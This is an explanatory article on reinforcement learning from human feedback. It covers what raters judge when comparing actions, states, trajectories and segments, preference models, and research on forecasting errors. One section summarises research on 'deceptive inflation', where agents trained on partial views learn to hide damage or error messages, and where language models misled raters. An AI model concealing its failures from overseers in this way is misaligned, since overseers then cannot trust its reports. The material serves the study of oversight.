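# Asking people about the long-run results of AI agents' behaviour without making them forecast everything

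## What does a feedback method ask a person to judge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. Each action changes the agent's situation and gives it a score, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings a higher total. In the classical set-up, a designer writes the formula for the score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A rough formula based on its sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

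The goal can instead come from people's judgements of what the agent does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the version that learns from comparisons to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. It is now more commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and is best known for its use in training the language models behind chatbots.

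An agent acts over many steps, and much of what makes an action good or bad happens later. A person judging an action, a situation or a stretch of behaviour can therefore judge either how good it is now or how good it will turn out to be. Feedback methods differ in which judgement they require and in how much of the future the person has to know to make it.

### A robot with a parcel

For example, a delivery robot in an office building might earn 10 points for bringing a parcel to the right door and lose 1 point for every step. The robot's *state* is everything about its situation at one moment that affects what can happen next: where it is, whether it still has the parcel, and which doors are locked. An *action* is a step in some direction. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the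 task to its end, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, which people usually see as a video clip.

The *reward* is a number measuring how good one step is, leaving aside what it leads to. An ordinary step has reward −1. The last step has reward 9, which is −1 for the step plus 10 for completing the delivery. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, so a robot that delivers in six steps has a return of 5 × (−1) + 9 = 4. The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards over a segment.

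The *value* of a state is the return to be expected from that state onward, given how the agent will act. For a robot that takes the direct route, a state *k* steps from the door has value 10 − *k*: three steps away it is 7, eight steps away it is 2. The condition about how the agent will act matters. If the policy sends the robot round a loop of four extra steps, the state three steps from the door is worth 3, although nothing about the state itself has changed. (Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. The robot here does without one.)

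Two actions can have the same reward but lead to states of different value. Suppose the robot stands five steps from the door, and a step towards the door or away from it has a reward of −1. The two actions are equally good over a *horizon* of one step, where the horizon is the number of steps a judgement takes into account. But the step towards the door leads to a state of value 6 and the step away to a state of value 4, and this difference comes entirely from what happens afterwards. A person who prefers the step towards the door has made a *utility forecast*, which is her own estimate of what will follow, how likely it is and how much it matters.

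### From a choice to a trained agent

The simplest way to use human judgement would be to have a person assign the agent's reward at each step. Christiano and colleagues rule this out as too expensive, because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people find it hard to give numbers consistently. The usual method instead collects a modest number of judgements, fits a function that predicts them, and uses that function to train the agent for as long as needed.

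The judgement is most often a choice between two items, and the link from choices to numbers is a *preference model*, an assumed formula that connects a person's choice to the quantities behind it. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the returns of two trajectories, the probability that the person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)}$$

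Suppose delivery A takes six steps and has a return of 4, while delivery B takes seven steps and has a return of 3. The exponent is −1, so the probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Under the model, about 73 people in 100 would pick the faster run. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula therefore allows for errors and makes them more common when the returns are close.

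In practice the choices are known and the returns are not, so training uses the formula to infer the returns from the choices. A *reward model*, typically a neural network, starts with arbitrary numbers for each step and adds them up over each item. When the totals predict a choice that the person did not make, the training procedure adjusts the numbers. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person picks the six-step run and 1.31 if she picks the other. After enough comparisons, steps that often appear in the chosen items have high rewards. The agent then trains on these predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

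Comparisons between clips don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding the same amount to every reward raises the totals of two equally long clips equally, so the predicted choices don't change, and Christiano and colleagues simply rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The zero point would matter for the delivery robot. If an ordinary step came out at 0 instead of −1, the robot would have no reason to hurry, and at +1 it would gain by wandering for as long as the task allowed. The problem didn't arise in the 2017 experiments because the researchers had removed every ending that depended on the agent's behaviour.

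Later work so often cites the paper as the origin of RLHF in its present form because of those experiments. Researchers had trained agents from comparisons before, but on small problems and often with hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side: the agent acted and trained on the current reward model, the system sent a person pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the answers so far. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. A person could choose either clip, declare a tie, or say that she could not tell, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. On Qbert, the agent trained on human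 feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers thought this might be because short clips of that game are confusing. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed.

The instructions to the hired raters, printed in the paper's appendix, show that the raters were asked to judge reward. For the robotics tasks, they read, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so it earned no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. They also had a short list of what counted as good and bad in each task, such as shooting enemy ships or moving to the right. The raters didn't need to forecast, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm learned what leads to what,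 over as many as 50 million time steps per Atari game. In the delivery example, people would only need to prefer clips in which the parcel arrives. The reward model would assign a high number to the arrival, and the algorithm would find by trial and error that states near the door are worth more than states far from it.

Two of the paper's observations suggest that the separation was less clean in practice than in the instructions. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent ended up better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's actual score. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 1,400 artificial comparisons, computed from the true reward, did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. The researchers suggest this may be because the learned function gives positive numbers to whatever is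 usually *followed* by high reward. So both the raters and the fitting can introduce some value into a learned reward. Researchers also disagree about whether people who compare short clips are reporting partial return at all. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) is one of several works that build a rival preference model on the claim that people mentally extend what they see.

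### Actions, states and trajectories

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts the field by what a person compares: two actions in the same state, two states, or two whole trajectories. Comparisons of trajectory segments came later. What each of these three comparisons requires a person to judge depends on whether they take the question to be about immediate or long-run results.

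**Actions.** The robot is at a junction and the person says whether it should go left or right. On the short-term reading she compares the rewards of the two steps, which in the parcel example are always equal unless one of them completes the delivery. Even where the rewards do differ, Wirth and colleagues argue, such answers are hard to use. A preference between two actions holds only in the state where the person gave it, and nothing in it fixes how much a good step here is worth against a bad step somewhere else. The survey points to earlier experiments on human advice, by Knox and Stone and by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which feedback about immediate reward proved difficult to use and feedback about expected return was preferable. (The clips of Christiano and colleagues get round this difficulty by being comparable across states. A clip from the start of the corridor can meet a clip from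 its end, and a chain of such comparisons puts all the steps on one scale.)

On the long-term reading, the person says which action will lead to the better result. The agent then has almost nothing to compute, since it just takes the preferred action in each state, but it still has to generalise to states that nobody asked about. The person, however, has to know the long-term outcome of each action. In the strict version, this means the outcome under the best possible policy, which nobody may have found yet. Fürnkranz and colleagues made the judgement easier in 2012 by fixing a policy and showing the person sampled continuations.

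*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows how far the two readings can diverge. In it, a judging model takes the person's place and scores the actions of an agent doing household tasks. In one trajectory, the agent has to heat a mug. When the judging model was given only the immediate response to each action, it scored opening the microwave at 0.18. It scored the same action at 0.66 when the continuation it was given included heating the mug, and at 0.76 when it was given the full trajectory. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes a similar pattern in office-like tasks, where an agent changes files in an early turn and depends on those changes several turns later.

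When a method asks for preferences between states, the person compares two situations, such as the robot being in one corridor or another. Wirth and colleagues consider this more informative than comparing actions, because the answer relates distant parts of the task to each other. In their analysis, preferring one state to another means that some action available in the first is better than every action available in the second. They also consider it slightly less demanding, because the person doesn't have to weigh particular actions. But she still has to forecast what will happen from each state. Suppose one state is three steps from the door in a straight line, and the other is seven steps away along an open corridor. The nearer state looks better, with a value of 7 against 3. If a locked gate forces a detour of six more steps, the nearer state's value is actually 1, and a person who doesn't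 know about the gate will reasonably choose the wrong state.

Under the short-term reading, a state comparison shows which state is better in itself, but not whether one visit to the best state outweighs many visits to the second best. Choosing a policy requires settling that question. Long-term state preferences do settle it, because the agent should always move to the most preferred state within reach, but the algorithm needs to know which action leads where. These preferences also depend on the particular building and how the agent drives through it. This is why, as the survey notes, learned values are difficult to transfer to another setting, while learned rewards transfer easily. If a locked gate is unlocked, every forecast that took it into account is out of date, but the penalty for each step is unchanged.

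**Trajectories.** A person comparing two complete runs can see whether the parcel arrived, how many steps it took, and how often the robot bumped into walls. If everything that matters has happened by the end of the run, the short-term and long-term readings coincide and the person has nothing left to forecast. Wirth and colleagues call this "arguably" the least demanding type of preference. The hedge is fair, because the ordering is based on what a person would need to know, and how much effort people spend or how often they are wrong is a separate question. Consequences can also come after the run ends. For example, a robot that delivers on time but leaves a wet floor behind it has a bad consequence that the recording does not show.

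A choice between two runs shows only which one was better, so the algorithm, rather than the person, has to work out which steps were responsible. This task is called *credit assignment*. If the nine-step run lost because of a detour at the second step, the person's answer doesn't identify that step. One early shortcut, which the survey describes, assumes that every step contributed equally. For the six-step delivery with return 4, it credits each step with 0.67, when the true rewards are −1 for each of the first five steps and 9 for the last.

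The problem has persisted in later, more refined methods. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a standard algorithm learning from comparisons gave most states within a segment a similar, average reward. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how, when training simply spreads a final result over all the steps before it, useless steps in successful runs gain credit and useful steps in failed runs lose it. That paper is about automatic success signals, not human choices, but a choice between whole runs is just as coarse.

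Trajectory comparisons also assume that differences in starting point don't sway the person's judgement. A robot that starts three steps from the door and wastes two steps earns 5, while one that starts eight steps away and drives perfectly earns 2. A person who prefers the first run may be responding to its luckier start. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories from different starting states. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues compared segments that generally did start from different states, and reported that their method could handle them. Both statements can be true if the raters followed the instruction to ignore how the agent had reached its starting state, because the starting state then wouldn't affect their judgement. If they didn't follow it, the reward model was learning partly from how lucky each segment's start was.

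The other assumption is that the person's verdict can be broken down into rewards for single steps, each depending only on the state and action that the system records. This assumption fails when the verdict depends on something the person knows and the agent doesn't. For example, she may give a run a low rating because the robot rolled through a meeting. If the robot's state has no entry for meetings, the algorithm has to attribute the low rating to something else.

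| What the person compares | If she judges the present | If she judges the long run | Who forecasts in the long-run case | Who assigns credit in the long-run case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions in one state | Which step is better in itself? | Which step will lead to the better result? | The person | The person |
| Two states | Which situation is better in itself? | From which situation will things go better? | The person | The person |
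| Two full trajectories | The same question as for the long run, if all consequences fall within the run | Which run turned out better? | Nobody: the outcome is visible | The algorithm |

From top to bottom, the table shows a trade-off between how easy a judgement is to make and how easy it is to learn from. A long-run judgement of a single action is hard to make, but it is easy to learn from because the person has already done the forecasting and attached the result to one step. A judgement of a whole run is easier to make but hard to learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues report the same tension in practice. Coarse feedback gives people more context but creates credit-assignment problems, while fine feedback simplifies the learning but is often tedious or impractical to provide. The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) use full trajectories,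 and the researchers suspect that credit assignment caused the noise in their results. They say that shorter segments would have eased the problem.

Segments are a compromise. They take people less effort to judge than full trajectories, according to *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), and a short clip gives the algorithm fewer steps to divide the credit among. But the clip doesn't show the outcome, so the question again has two readings: the person can judge what the clip contains or guess what comes after it. The 2017 method relies on people to judge what the clip contains and on the agent's own experience for the long-run results. That works when an agent can fail millions of times in a simulator with little harm, but otherwise somebody still has to say where an action leads.

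Researchers have tried several ways to reduce how much a person must forecast. Some divide behaviour into segments and vary the segment length and the wording of the question, or ask for a rating instead of a choice. Some have people approve or reject one step at a time. Others ask only about parts of a problem and have a planner combine the answers, or wait to ask until the person can see the real or simulated consequences.

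## Why is it hard to say how good a state will turn out to be?

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the door by two routes. The short one runs beside an open stairwell and takes 2 steps, so it is worth 10 − 2 = 8 if nothing goes wrong. The safe one goes round the stairwell, takes 6 steps and is worth 4. If the robot falls down the stairs, the run ends with a return of −20. Let *p* be the chance of a fall on the short route. The value of setting out on it is then

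$$8(1-p) - 20p = 8 - 28p$$

This equals 4 when *p* is 1/7, so the short route is better only if the chance of a fall is below about 14%.

Two people can agree on all these numbers except *p* and give opposite answers. Someone who thinks the robot falls once in 20 attempts values the short route at 6.6 and prefers it, while someone who thinks it falls once in 5 values it at 2.4 and prefers the safe one. A training procedure that uses only their choices can easily misclassify this disagreement about skill as a disagreement about goals. If it sets everybody's estimate of the chance at 1 in 20, it can fit the second person's choice only by treating a fall as a loss of more than 72 points for her, when she counts it as 20.

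The chance of a fall is one of several things a person has to estimate when she makes a utility forecast:

| What she has to estimate | In the example | Main evidence on how people do it |
|---|---|---|
| How the world will respond | Is the floor by the stairwell slippery? | Models of people who misunderstand their surroundings |
| How the agent will act from here on | Does the robot steer well enough to keep off the edge? | People judging clips of a self-driving car, and simulations |
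| How likely each continuation is | Is a fall nearer to 1 in 20 or 1 in 5? | Choices between lotteries |
| How much each result matters | Is a fall as bad as losing 20 points, or 60? | People using or imagining a software tool |
| How to add results up over time | Do seconds saved every day outweigh a repair next year? | Choices between payments at different dates |

Only the evidence about how the agent will act comes from people giving feedback meant to train an agent. The experiments with lotteries, delayed payments and software apply here only if people judge an agent's future much as they judge their own.

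### Predicting the world and the agent

A person who doesn't know that the cleaners have just polished the floor will put *p* too low, however well she knows the robot. Researchers have mostly studied such errors by inferring people's beliefs from their actions. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) mention two examples in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues attributed people's poor actions to a misunderstanding of how the environment works. In 2020, Gong and Zhang jointly inferred people's goals and their mistaken beliefs about the environment.

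Dandekar and colleagues focus on beliefs about the agent. They describe a car that can drive straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road away from it. A rater who sees a clip of flawless driving along the cliff may well prefer it. But that preference helps only if the trained car can reproduce the driving and keep driving well after the point where the clip ended. Otherwise, the preference trains the car to take a route where it could drive off the cliff.

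Their preference model uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in that state, later effects included. In an earlier model, people work out advantages for an agent that acts optimally from then on. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that people have in mind the policy they expect the agent to follow after training. Their model sums the advantages under that policy over each clip and uses the sums in place of returns in the Bradley–Terry formula. If two clips show only the first step onto each of the robot's routes, the advantage of the step onto the short route minus that of the other step is 4 − 28*p*. The person who puts *p* at 1 in 20 would then choose the short route with probability 0.93, and the person who puts it at 1 in 5 would choose it with probability 0.17.

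The researchers used clips from a driving simulator to test whether real people's answers depend on such beliefs. They randomly split participants into three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking successfully, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake, and the other drove more cautiously. The instructions presented the answers as a way to improve the car, so that participants would think about what a learning car might do in similar situations.

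People who had seen the bad driving favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the one who saw the good driving. The control group didn't differ significantly from either group.

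The study has several limitations. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 in each group, using only answers in which people reported extremely high confidence. The crash video might also have made a crash seem worse, not just more likely. Right after the video, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and the group that had seen the crashes wrote less favourable answers. This supports the explanation that the video lowered their opinion of the car, but it doesn't rule out that it also made crashes seem worse. The researchers didn't train a car on the answers, so the study shows that preferences changed, but not how much better or worse the resulting driving would be.

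Dandekar and colleagues argue that, in general, a rater should hold the belief about the agent whose answers lead to the best policy that training can reach from the given set of questions. She should judge every action as if a perfect agent would carry on from there only in a special case, where the agent can learn the optimal policy and receives unlimited answers without errors. Suppose the delivery robot will fall in 1 of 5 attempts beside the stairwell, whatever anyone teaches it. A rater who imagines a perfect robot will send it that way, for an average return of 2.4, while a rater who knows its limits will send it round, for a return of 4.

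They also prove that if a rater misjudges the long-run worth of one action by an amount δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) compared with the best it could have learned, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point could lead to a loss of up to 10, because in the worst case the agent keeps returning to the state where it learned the wrong action. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and an agent that stores a separate choice for each state. Mistakes could spread further in a neural network, where learning about one state changes behaviour in others.

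The researchers tested the idea with simulated raters on a grid of 49 cells with a goal and two cliffs. The agents made a fixed share of their moves at random, and the raters' assumption about that share could be right or wrong. When half of the agent's moves were random, it earned −7.36 on average if the raters knew this and −8.45 if they assumed perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, it earned 7.92 if the raters knew this and 3.47 if they assumed half its moves were random. But with 10% random moves, agents did better when the raters wrongly assumed none (3.11) than when they assumed the right amount (1.47).

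A rater can't be expected to know the ideal belief, because it is about the agent as it will be after training, which depends partly on her own answers. Dandekar and colleagues treat this belief as a theoretical reference point. In practice, they recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations and showing them videos of its current behaviour, updated as training continues. They add that the videos must be representative, because videos that can correct raters' beliefs can also be used to steer their answers.

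### Imagining what a result will be like

The threshold of 1 in 7 also depends on how bad a fall is. If a fall takes off 60 points instead of 20, the short route is better only when the chance of a fall is below 1 in 17. Misjudging how much a result matters can therefore change the answer, just as misjudging the robot's skill can. People are most likely to misjudge a result when they have never experienced it and have to imagine it.

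Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, compared imagined results with experienced ones. They used a PowerPoint toolbar that guesses which text style the user wants and offers its guesses as icons. Its usefulness depended on how difficult the styling task was, how many icons it showed and how much work the best icon saved. Combinations of these three factors gave 18 outcomes. To measure how much each outcome was worth to a person, they asked her to compare it with a gamble, such as a toolbar that is the best possible in 80% of uses and the worst possible in the rest. If she is indifferent between the two, the outcome has a utility of 0.8 for her, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

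Thirteen people answered by imagining the toolbar from descriptions and screenshots. Their sessions averaged half an hour, but they found the questions hard to understand and sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. Eight others used the toolbar, doing 10 styling tasks with each of the two options before answering, so every question took 20 tasks. Their sessions averaged two hours, spread over two sittings, and they became tired.

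The two groups' average utilities differed significantly in a joint test of all 18 outcomes (p < 0.01), and most outcomes scored higher among people who had used the toolbar. Hui and Boutilier believe that people who hadn't used it underestimated how much small savings are worth over repeated use. The evidence for this is thin, because only one outcome differed significantly by itself and 21 people are very few for a joint test of so many outcomes. The design also can't show which group's answers were closer to people's true preferences, as the researchers acknowledge.

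A little experience didn't simply produce a weaker version of the same effect. Another nine people had a training session with the toolbar and then answered from imagination. They tended to give *lower* utilities than people who had never used it. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the session was long enough for people to notice the effort of searching through icons, but too short for them to notice the benefit. Eight more people had the training session and then tried out the options for the first five questions only. Their answers came closer to those of the full-experience group and took an hour. A short clip of an agent could mislead a rater in the same way as the training session if it shows the effort an action takes and ends before the benefit arrives. (Some methods let people see the consequences before they judge.)

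In one case, people who used the toolbar liked an outcome less than people who only imagined it. The task was difficult, and the toolbar showed ten icons, one of which was exactly right. Hui and Boutilier attribute the difference to people not expecting the right icon to be so hard to find. If so, the people who imagined the outcome misjudged what would happen, not how much they would mind it. A single rating of how good an outcome is doesn't show which of these errors someone made.

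### Combining chances, results and delays

A person might know every chance and every result and still find it hard to combine them. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, study this difficulty in choices about money. They propose that two options are easy to compare when they differ a lot in value relative to how much they differ in their features. For lotteries, the measure of ease is the ratio

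$$\frac{|\text{difference in expected value}|}{\text{average gap between outcomes, matched from worst to best}}$$

where a person's own valuation of money can replace the plain amounts.

With a 1 in 20 chance of a fall, the robot's two routes differ in expected value by 6.6 − 4 = 2.6. The short route is 24 points worse than the safe one in the 5% of cases where the robot falls and 4 points better in the other 95%, so the average size of the gap is 0.05 × 24 + 0.95 × 4 = 5. The ratio of the difference in expected value to this average gap is 2.6/5, or 0.52. The safe route of 6 steps and another safe route of 8 steps differ by only 2 points, but the shorter one is better in every case, so the ratio is 2/2 = 1, the highest possible. Shubatt and Yang's theory therefore implies that people will answer more reliably when comparing the two safe routes. Applied to expected values, the Bradley–Terry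 formula implies the opposite because it depends only on the difference in value. It gives 93% correct answers for the first comparison and 88% for the second.

The experiments support the idea that the ratio matters. When people faced the same pair of lotteries twice, they changed their answer about 16% of the time for the easiest pairs and nearly 30% for the hardest. For payments at different dates, the figure rose from about 5% to about 20%. It rose similarly for phone plans, where one answer was correct, so the researchers could also count mistakes. These relationships remained when the researchers controlled for the difference in value. This suggests that comparing a fast, risky agent run with a slow, safe one may produce noisier answers than a standard preference model predicts, although nobody in these experiments was judging an agent.

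The form of the question can also reverse the answer. An experiment with 151 people included a lottery with a 19% chance of paying $23.50 and another with a 94% chance of paying $4.75, both worth about $4.47 on average. Most people chose low-risk lotteries like the second over high-risk ones like the first. But when people compared each lottery with a list of sure amounts, they valued the high-risk ones more. When they instead said what chance of winning $24 would be just as good as each lottery, they valued the low-risk ones more.

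Shubatt and Yang attribute the reversal to people's tendency to choose values near the middle of a scale when they are unsure where an option belongs. A lottery with a top prize of $23.50 could be worth anything from nothing to $23.50, so uncertainty raises its valuation towards the middle of that range. The $4.75 lottery is easy to price because it is nearly a sure amount, and the middle of its range is below its average payout. But the high-risk lottery is easier to place than the low-risk one on a scale of chances of winning $24. Consistent with this explanation, people reported 56% more uncertainty about their valuations of high-risk than of low-risk lotteries when pricing them in money, but 16% less when stating chances.

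The same thing happened with delayed payments. Another 152 people mostly chose smaller, earlier payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days, over larger, later ones, such as $27 in 750 days. But they valued the later payments more when they stated the value as an amount of money today. When they instead gave the delay at which receiving $27.50 would be equally attractive, they valued the earlier payments more. They were 32% less uncertain about the later payments than the earlier ones when they answered in delays, and 10% more uncertain when they answered in money, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

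In another experiment, with 302 people, the way people were asked to value delayed payments changed how patient they seemed. Those who stated what a delayed payment was worth in present money showed the familiar pattern of impatience about short delays and patience about long ones. People who answered by giving a delay were more patient than the first group about short delays and less patient about long ones. If feedback on agents works similarly, a designer can't tell how much people care about later results without considering how she asked.

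We can ask the same two kinds of question about the robot's routes. One is how many points the short route is worth, and the other is what chance of a fall would make it equal to the safe one. A person who combined everything perfectly would give consistent answers, 8 − 28*p* to the first and 1 in 7 to the second. The reversals give some reason to doubt that real people's answers would be consistent. But the valuation experiments involved only gains, and a fall is a loss, so we can't infer from them in which direction the answers would be off.

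### Judging from a partial view

A forecast also has to start from the right state, and a person who watches through a camera or reads a log may not know what state the agent is in. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people judge behaviour that they only partly see. In its model, the rater sees a sequence of observations *o* and forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), which assigns a probability to each sequence of states *s* that could have produced it. She then judges the behaviour by its average return under that belief. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

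Standard training attributes her choices to what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that contain no randomness, it therefore learns the apparent return

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

where *G* is the true return and *o*(*s*) is what the rater sees when *s* happens. The agent then learns whatever has the highest apparent return on average.

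Suppose the delivery robot can cut through a storeroom without a camera and arrive in 4 steps, for a return of 6. It always knocks over equipment worth 5 points on the way, so the true return is 1. The rater sees the robot go in and come out, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it damaged something. She values the run at 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and prefers it to a visible trip of 6 steps, which is worth 4. Training on her choices teaches the robot to take the storeroom route every time.

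Lang and colleagues also show in what ways the resulting behaviour can be worse than the best behaviour. A rater can overestimate a run, as here by 4.5 points, or underestimate it. Averaged over all the runs of any policy,

$$\text{apparent return} = \text{true return} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the one that is truly best. It has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, which is possible only if the rater overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. The researchers call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*. Their definition depends only on these averages, so it doesn't require any intention to deceive. They call lesser underestimation *overjustification*, where the agent gives up some real value to make its good behaviour visible. If the robot in the storeroom were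 careful and never broke anything, its true return would be 6. A suspicious rater who put the chance of damage at 80% would value the run at 2, so the robot would be trained to take the visible trip, worth 4.

These results are proofs, supported by small experiments with simulated raters. In one experiment, an agent installing software could hide its error messages. Whether it learned to do so depended on how suspicious the simulated rater was of a log without errors, and the behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe two cases with real people. In the first, from 2017, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. In the second, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, language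 models led people with limited time or expertise to think that the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

The rater's partial view would do no harm in one case, where she knew exactly which policy the agent was following and how the environment worked, and reasoned perfectly from both. The apparent and the true return would then be the same on average, but she would have made the whole forecast herself. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and note that such a rater could give correct feedback without watching anything.

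A complete view wouldn't remove every difficulty either. In Lang and Forré's example, a person can read every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. They also point out that even someone who fully understands what happened may not have enough access to her own values to give a number for how good it was.

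## What do people judge when they compare two short segments?

Even when a clip is short, a person may still think about what happens after it ends. Suppose the delivery robot is 4 steps from the door. In segment A it takes 2 steps towards the door, and in segment B it takes 2 steps away. The robot loses 1 point per step and neither clip shows a delivery, so the rewards in the two clips are identical. If she prefers A, she has made a forecast, and if the preference model doesn't account for that forecast, it can end up in the learned reward.

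### Three ways to score a segment

The three main preference models all use the Bradley–Terry formula, but they put different scores into it. Suppose a segment starts in state $s_0$, earns rewards $r_0$ to $r_{T-1}$ over $T$ steps, and ends in state $s_T$. The most common model, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, takes the partial return as the score:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

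Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state for an agent that acts optimally from then on, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return to expect from taking action $a$ in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The *regret* of a segment is

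$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term is the value that one action gives away, which is the action's advantage under optimal behaviour with the sign reversed. Some papers therefore use the negative of regret and call it *cumulative advantage*. People tend to choose the segment with less regret under this model, so minus the regret goes into the formula. If chance plays no part in the task, the values of the states in the middle cancel out, which leaves

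$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

This is what the agent could expect at the start, minus what it has collected and can still expect at the end.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, leave out the start state. They also replace the correct value of the end state with the person's own estimate $V$, which may be wrong:

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)$$

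As before, a state *k* steps from the door is worth 10 − *k*, so the robot starts in a state worth 6 and ends in one worth 8 in segment A and 4 in segment B. For a person who knows these values, the three models give:

| Score | Segment A | Segment B | Probability that she chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0 | 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4 | 0.98 |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 + 8 = 6 | −2 + 4 = 2 | 0.98 |

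Now suppose she wrongly believes that the corridor in segment B has a connecting door, so that B ends 1 step from the goal. She then values B's end state at 9 and the whole segment at 7, compared with 6 for A, so she chooses B with probability 0.73. Partial return still predicts an even split, because none of its terms depend on her belief.

Regret and bootstrapped return agree here because both segments start in the same place, but they can disagree when the starts differ. In segment C, the robot starts 8 steps from the door and takes 2 steps towards it. In segment D, it starts 4 steps away, takes one step back and returns. C has no regret and D has a regret of 2, so the regret model predicts that a person will choose C with probability 0.88. But C has a bootstrapped return of 2 and D has one of 4, so the bootstrapped model predicts that she'll choose D with the same probability. Her choice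 depends on whether she judges how well the robot drove or how well placed it is at the end.

When chance is involved, the regret model can also predict that people will prefer a clip of an accident. Suppose the robot takes the short route beside the stairwell, with a 1 in 20 chance of a fall, and falls. The short route was still the right decision, since it is worth 6.6 and the safe route only 4, so a clip of the fall has a regret of 0 and a clip of the safe route has a regret of 2.6. The model predicts that a person who sees both will prefer the fall with probability 0.93. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they judge. For people who judge outcomes, they suggest using the second formula for regret even where there is chance, because it includes the effect of luck.

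### What people chose in a delivery game

To compare partial return with regret, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the game. Each move loses 1 point, or 2 on brick, and some cells contain a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that subtracts 1. The researchers explained these rules to participants, describing the points as dollars, and let them drive the van. This let the researchers calculate the partial return and regret of every segment without guessing what people wanted.

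The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They excluded 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 more who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one at least once. This left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

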